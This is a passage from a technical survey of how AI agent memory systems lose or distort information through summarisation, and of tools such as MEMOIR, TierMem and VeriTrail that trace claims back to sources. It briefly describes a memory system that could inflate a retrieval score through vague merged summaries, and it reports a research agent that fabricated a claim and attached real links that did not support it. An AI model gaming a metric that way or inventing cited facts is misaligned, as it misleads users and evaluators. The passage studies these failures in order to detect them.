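The same confusion can distort tests of memory systems. *MEMOIR* (Anand, Raj and colleagues, 2026) points out that a merged entry usually inherits the identifiers of everything that went into it. If a test counts a search as successful whenever it returns an entry with the right source identifier, a system could score well by merging its whole memory into a few vague summaries, each carrying hundreds of identifiers. *MEMOIR* therefore counts a source as found only if the supporting text is still in the part of the entry that the model reads.

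Checking each rewrite only against the previous version can miss errors that build up gradually. The second version above is close to the first and the third is close to the second, so a lenient judge might accept every step. A judge who compared the fourth version with the ticket and the policy would see the problem at once, but only if the store had kept them.

### Summaries with pointers to the original text

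The simplest remedy is to keep the original records and use them directly. When Zhang and colleagues let agents choose what to store, the agents quickly filled the space for original solutions and wrote few lessons. Memory containing only original solutions performed as well as or better than memory containing both. But the number of original records grows without limit, and reading them all for every question takes a lot of compute.

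*From Lossy to Verified* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TierMem, a system that permanently stores a conversation in pages of about 1,000 tokens and writes short summaries that point to the pages they came from. When a question arrives, a small model called the router reads the relevant summaries and decides whether they are enough to answer it. If they aren't, the system opens the linked pages first and searches the rest only if it needs to.

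On 1,540 questions about the long conversations in LoCoMo, accuracy was 75.5% with summaries alone, 87.3% with original pages alone, and 85.1% with the combination. Zhu and colleagues report that the combination processed 54% less text than the version that always used the pages, but this figure excludes the router's input. Including it, the reduction is about 46%.

The pointers helped moderately. When the summaries fell short, the version with pointers answered 81.7% of questions correctly, compared with 77.5% for a version that searched all the pages by keyword instead. The comparison isn't exact, because the two versions sent slightly different sets of questions to the pages. Over all questions, the gain was 1.5 points.

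Zhu and colleagues also examined the 378 questions that the summaries alone got wrong. In 41% of cases the information was missing, and in 29% the summary had become too general, for example by turning "Sweden" into "her home country". The router sent 272 of these questions to the original pages. It answered the other 106 from the summaries, which contained the answer to only ten of them.

The router is limited because it judges the summaries without seeing the originals. It can detect that a book title is missing, but it would have more trouble with "Releases need a security review", which gives a complete, unhedged answer to a question about any release. The pointer to the policy would be there, but nothing in the summary would prompt the router to follow it.

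After opening the pages, TierMem can write what it found into a new or existing summary, with pointers to the pages. Over three rounds of the same questions, the number it answered from summaries rose from 932 to 1,224, while accuracy stayed at about 85%. Unlike in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, updating did no visible harm, perhaps because each new finding came from the original text. But three rounds is a short test, and repeating the same questions is the ideal case for such a system.

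### Checks before a merge

MEMOIR tries to prevent the loss by testing each merge before it takes effect. One model proposes a shorter entry to replace several others, and a second model judges it under three prompts: one to check whether every fact, name, number and date is still recoverable, one to go through the originals as a checklist, and one to search hard for a lost fact. At least two of the three verdicts must be favourable, or all three if one of the old entries has often proved useful. The new entry must also be at least 10% shorter than the originals and keep at least 45% of their significant words, so a search can still find it. The system archives the old entries so it can undo the merge.

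Anand and colleagues compared 100 merges that passed these checks with 100 unchecked ones on LoCoMo. A different model found lost information in none of the checked merges and in 18 of the unchecked ones. Of 1,120 test questions that the memory could answer before merging, 24 became unanswerable after the unchecked merges and three after the checked ones, so the checks don't catch everything.

Zero losses in 100 merges is compatible with a true loss rate of up to 2.95%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an entry that went through ten merges would have about a 26% chance of losing something, if the risk at each merge is independent. The experiment didn't follow entries through repeated merges.

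The judges compare a merged entry with the entries it replaces, which may already be rewrites, so the checks can't restore a condition that an earlier merge dropped. Their prompts also cover only information that was lost or changed. The model that writes the merge has instructions to add nothing, but no judge checks specifically for additions like the "recent research" in the sweetener text.

Merging entries cautiously saves little space. The 100 checked merges shortened the active memory by 1.42%, close to the 1.55% from unchecked merges, because these conversations contained few true duplicates. A more aggressive version that also deleted entries shortened it by 7.15%, but lost information in 63% of its operations.

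### Citing sources after a summary

A model that works from a summary may also have trouble identifying which document a claim came from. Coding agents and similar programs often face this problem because they replace the earlier part of a long session with a summary when the context fills up, a step known as compaction. *REMORY* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) supplements the summary with up to 4,096 "soft tokens", lists of numbers that the language model processes as if they were words. A separate network produces these tokens from the full history and the summary, and is trained to make the model continue as it would have with the full history.

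The test used Qwen3.8-27B on 92 questions about large collections of documents. Coverage measures how much of the expected content the answers contained, and citation F1 measures how well the model cited the source documents for that content.

| Text in the model's context | Coverage | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All the documents | 72.5 | 56.6 |
| A summary | 67.6 | 57.0 |
| A summary and additional text | 67.5 | 56.9 |
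| A summary and soft tokens | 68.0 | 61.0 |

The soft tokens improved citations by four points and left coverage almost unchanged. Lengthening the summary by the same amount of text didn't help. The model cited no better when given all the documents than when given the summary, which suggests that the difficulty lies partly in matching claims to sources and not only in what the summary leaves out.

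Soft tokens make an entry harder to trace because they are derived from the whole history and influence what the model writes next, but nobody can read them. After the next compaction, the network uses them as part of its input for a new set, so they are also rewritten repeatedly, and a lost qualifier would be invisible. Xia and colleagues keep the exact records in an archive that the agent can search. To find out what the tokens contributed to a given sentence, an auditor would have to remove them and run the model again.

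## VeriTrail: tracing one claim back through saved intermediate texts

If a memory store keeps the old text of every entry as well as the sources, an investigator can take one claim from an entry and look for the rewrite that introduced it. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) automates this search. It needs a lineage graph with a saved text at every node: the sources, everything a model wrote along the way, and the final output. An arrow from one text to another means that the first was in the model's input when it wrote the second, so the graph records only which texts the model was given. VeriTrail adds judgements, one claim at a time, about whether the texts support the claim.

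### Working backwards from a claim

A separate program first splits the final output into self-contained claims that can be checked. VeriTrail then works through the graph in rounds. In the first round, it takes the texts that the model read when it wrote the output and splits them into numbered sentences. A language model lists the numbers of all sentences that strongly imply that all or part of the claim is true or false, and summarizes them. VeriTrail discards any number that doesn't match a sentence, so the model can't invent a quotation.

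A second model call gives the verdict. A claim is "fully supported" if a careful reader would infer all of it from the evidence without outside knowledge, "not fully supported" if the reader would infer only some or none of it, and "inconclusive" if the evidence is ambiguous or conflicting.

In the next round, VeriTrail goes one step further back. If the verdict was "fully supported" or "inconclusive", it reads only the inputs of the texts that supplied evidence. If the verdict was "not fully supported", it reads the inputs of every text it has just checked, in case it overlooked something. The search ends at the sources, or earlier if the verdict is "not fully supported" q times in a row, where the user chooses q.

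The judge evaluates all the evidence from a round together. Suppose the claim is that a company bought two startups in 2020 to expand into healthcare. The first purchase appears in one summary, the second in another, and the strategy in a third. VeriTrail can accept the claim even though no summary supports it alone. It also keeps evidence already found in a source while it traces the other texts further back. This would matter for agent memory, because a rewrite often combines an older entry with a new message.

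### A supported claim and an unsupported one

Microsoft's blog post *VeriTrail* works through two claims from GraphRAG, a system that answers questions about large document collections in several steps. The first claim is that legislative efforts have been made to address the high cost of diabetes supplies in the United States. VeriTrail accepts the claim and returns one sentence from each of four texts: a partial answer about a North Carolina bill to cap insulin prices, a report used to produce that answer, a short description of the state's General Assembly, and a quotation about the bill in the source. A reader can check the claim by reading these four sentences.

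The second claim is that problems with repairing electric car batteries contribute to weak car sales in China. In the partial answer one step back, such problems only "may" contribute. VeriTrail does not find full support for the claim there or in the reports behind it, and traces the error to the final answer.

For an unsupported claim, VeriTrail reports the stage of the last texts in its backward search that supported the claim. Those texts contain the claim but their inputs do not, so the error probably entered when the model wrote them. If the search ends without finding a text that supports the claim, VeriTrail attributes the error to the final output. If some verdicts were inconclusive and none was "fully supported", it reports no stage.

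### The running example with a summary in between

Suppose the agent first summarizes its four sources as "The 12 June release needs a security review. The team is having lunch that day", and later writes its memory entry from this summary. VeriTrail finds the entry's claim in the first sentence of the summary, then reads the four sources. It may select only the chat message (c), or also the ticket (a) and the policy (b). Either way, the verdict is "fully supported", and the result is again a flat list, without the lunch message (d).

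The ticket and the policy are easy to miss because neither implies the claim alone, so the model has to connect them. In the experiments, VeriTrail split long inputs into prompts of at most 40 sentences, so two related messages could end up in different prompts. Without c, VeriTrail might then reject a valid entry and identify the summary as the source of the error. Metropolitansky and Larson saw similar failures with novels, where evidence is often scattered. For example, VeriTrail rejected the claim that the stories of three women in *Weyward* are interconnected.

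VeriTrail is better suited to gradual changes. In the earlier chain of rewrites that ended in "Releases need a security review", it would compare that final claim with each older version in turn, instead of comparing each version only with the previous one. The judge might accept "June releases need a security review" as support, but should reject "The June release needs a security review because of payments". VeriTrail would then trace the error to the version about June releases.

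### Tests on novels and news articles

Metropolitansky and Larson built two datasets that include every intermediate text. For *FABLES+*, models summarized 22 novels, averaging 118,000 tokens each, through hierarchical summarization. In this method, a model summarizes each part of a book, then groups of those summaries, until only one summary is left. This process produced a graph of about 71 texts per book. The final summaries contained 734 claims, of which 14% were unsupported.

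*DiverseSumm+* uses GraphRAG on 1,479 news articles. A model extracts people, organizations, other entities and their relationships from the articles, and merges duplicate descriptions. It then writes reports on groups of related entities. To answer a question, it writes partial answers from these reports and combines them. The answers to 20 questions contained 560 claims, 26% of them unsupported. The graph behind each answer had about 114,000 texts. The five people who labelled the claims often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and 0.68 for claims that none of them reported feeling unsure about.

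The first figure in each table cell is for the novels, and the second is for the news articles. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. VeriTrail and the retrieval method both used GPT-4o.

| Method | Macro F1 | Unsupported claims found | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, q = 1 | 74.0 / 76.6 | 86.5% / 89.8% | $0.90 / $1.22 |
| VeriTrail, q = 3 | 84.5 / 79.5 | 70.8% / 55.9% | $1.20 / $2.12 |
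| Judging from the 15 most similar source passages | 69.6 / 75.1 | 69.8% / 57.5% | $0.12 / $0.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, reading all the sources | 61.1 / 49.8 | 31.2% / 70.1% | $0.38 / $3.37 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, reading as much as fits | 60.7 / 62.9 | 17.7% / 29.1% | $0.06 / $0.54 |

With q = 1, VeriTrail found most of the unsupported claims, but its rejections were correct 44% of the time for the novels and 55% for the news. Raising q to 3 increased these figures to 76% and 85%, but VeriTrail then missed many more unsupported claims.

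On the news articles, VeriTrail with q = 3 scored only slightly higher than the retrieval method and cost about 50 times as much. Using a cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with q = 1 reduced the cost to 9 to 14 cents per claim. With q = 3, VeriTrail read 47% of the texts for a typical claim about a novel, but only 1% for a claim from GraphRAG, where the graph was larger.

Tracing through the intermediate texts did not always improve the verdicts. In a smaller test, the researchers kept the tracing but selected evidence by similarity instead of with a language model. On the novels, this version's best macro F1 was 61.5, below the 66.6 for retrieval without tracing. On the news articles, tracing raised macro F1 from 72.2 to 77.7. Someone who only wants to know whether a claim has support may therefore do about as well by searching the sources directly and choosing the evidence carefully, but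 finding where an error entered requires the intermediate texts.

VeriTrail most often traced errors to steps that merge material from several texts. For the novels, it traced 47% of the claims it had correctly identified as unsupported to summaries of summaries, 32% to the final summaries and 20% to the first summaries of each book's parts. For GraphRAG, it traced 41% to the reports on groups of entities and 22% to the final answers.

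Nobody has checked these locations against correct ones, because the human labels cover only whether each final claim is supported. Versions of VeriTrail with different settings and models gave similar distributions, but they could all make the same mistakes. Each version also averaged only 24 to 32 such claims per dataset.

### Which agent made the mistake

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, applied a similar idea to deep research systems, in which several agents search the web, take notes and write a report with citations. They studied Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. For each sentence, a language model compares the text with the inputs of the agent that wrote it and looks for four kinds of error:

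- hallucination, if the inputs do not fully support the sentence;
- uncited input reliance, if the support depends on input passages without citations;
- uncited output, if the supporting passages have citations but the sentence has none;
- insufficient citations, if the sentence omits some of the citations it needs.

To trace a faulty sentence in the final report, the program first tests the agent that wrote the report. If it finds an error there, it stops and attributes the error to that agent. Otherwise it moves to the agents that wrote the supporting passages and repeats the test.

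Agents that summarized or excerpted one document at a time made the fewest mistakes, with errors in 0.9% to 14.9% of the outputs tested. AI-Q's search summaries, which cover several documents at once, had errors in 62% of sentences, and its researcher agent's notes had errors in 71%. The agents used different models, so the number of documents may not explain the whole difference.

The program traced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports to the orchestrator, the agent that assembles the report. The share was 52.6% for MS-Agent and 100% for TrajectoryKit. Most of the orchestrator's errors in AI-Q concerned citations, and about 30% were hallucinations. In TrajectoryKit, which used a small model throughout, 95% of the errors were hallucinations.

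These figures may exaggerate the orchestrator's role, because the search starts there and stops at the first error. If a researcher agent invents a fact and the orchestrator then leaves out the citation, the search counts only the orchestrator's error. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) cites AgentHallu, a study in which early errors dominated later failures. That finding may therefore conflict with these figures less than it seems to.

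Some errors did pass through the orchestrator unchanged. In one case, a search summary contained a fabricated commitment by the US Space Force to share tracking data with other agencies. The researcher agent repeated the claim and added links to real articles, none of which contained it, and the orchestrator copied the claim and the links into the final report.

Hirsch and colleagues tested two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. In one, they told the orchestrator not to use uncited information. In the other, they gave it original web excerpts instead of the researcher's notes. With each change, the share of sentences whose citations supported them rose from 64.5% to about 70%. The standard errors were three to four points, so either gain could be due to chance.

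The tests can also be wrong. On 50 sentences, the program's label matched the human one 76% of the time. If mistakes are independent, a trace that needs three such tests would get all of them right only 44% of the time. Unlike VeriTrail, the program follows the supporting sentence at each step instead of the original claim. A claim that changes a little at every step could therefore pass every test, and the search would reach a source without flagging any step as an error.

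### Inherited citations

The program has three ways of deciding which citations belong to a sentence. In the semantic method, a language model uses the surrounding text to choose the citations. The extracted method cites a copied passage to the web page it came from. The structural method, for notes that do not cite sources sentence by sentence, assigns each sentence every source listed for the note or, in TrajectoryKit, every page the agent found.

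Hirsch and colleagues point out that the structural method errs towards finding support. In the running example, a summary that inherits all four sources will pass a citation check, because the list contains everything the summary needs. The check can't show that the agent failed to cite the policy, or that the lunch message is irrelevant. Linera's sound rule has the same advantage and drawback.

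A long list of inherited sources protects the agent that wrote the summary, but according to the paper's pseudocode it can count against the next agent that uses the summary. The program tests a sentence's citations using only input passages whose citations all appear in that sentence. Suppose another agent reads the summary and writes the entry about the review, citing only c. The summary also inherited a, b and d, so the program ignores it and reports insufficient citations, even though c is enough.

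### Missing texts and mistaken judges

Claim-level tracing is only possible if someone has kept every intermediate text. The dataset that *FABLES+* extends did not include all of them, so Metropolitansky and Larson had to regenerate the higher-level summaries. A memory store that overwrites its entries loses its intermediate texts too. If it keeps only the raw records, an auditor can check a claim against the sources but can't find the rewrite that changed it. Keeping everything can take a lot of space. In the GraphRAG test, 3,199 pieces of source text led to about 111,000 further texts, most of them short descriptions.

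The links must be complete too. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) examined 400 memory entries that models had written from long conversations. When the sources cited for an entry did not support it, a search of the earlier conversation found enough support in nearly 60% of cases. A trace that followed only the citations would have wrongly rejected these entries, so the graph should include everything the model read.

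After the wider search, 17% to 21% of all entries still lacked support, and the models that Liu and Zhao tested as judges accepted between 59% and 89% of such entries. The exact rates are uncertain because models also produced most of the reference labels. False combinations of true facts were a particular problem. For example, a conversation may establish that someone moved to Boston and has a new job, but not that they moved because of the job. VeriTrail made similar mistakes, such as accepting the claim that a character's husband was named Harry on the evidence that she was eager to see Harry again.

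Even a correct verdict does not show how the model arrived at the claim. Suppose the summary in the running example mentions the payments module but not the review, and the model adds the review because it learned in training that such releases often need one. With q = 2, VeriTrail finds no support in the summary, continues to the sources, finds the chat message and gives a final verdict of "fully supported". A reader would have to check the first round's verdict to see that the summary did not support the claim about the review.

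Like BLIP's result, VeriTrail's may also omit texts that the model relied on. For example, VeriTrail may return only c when the model also used a and b. VeriTrail tests support, not influence. Metropolitansky and Larson call this support "faithfulness", but *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* uses that word for influence. If the model is still available, the saved texts would at least allow a removal test like ContextCite's.

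A supported claim can also be out of date. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on shared agent memory, gives the example of a booking confirmation that remains authentic after someone cancels the booking. If the team moves the payments module to July after the agent has written its entry, the entry still traces back to the ticket. VeriTrail would not check the announcement of the move, because the model did not read it when writing the entry.
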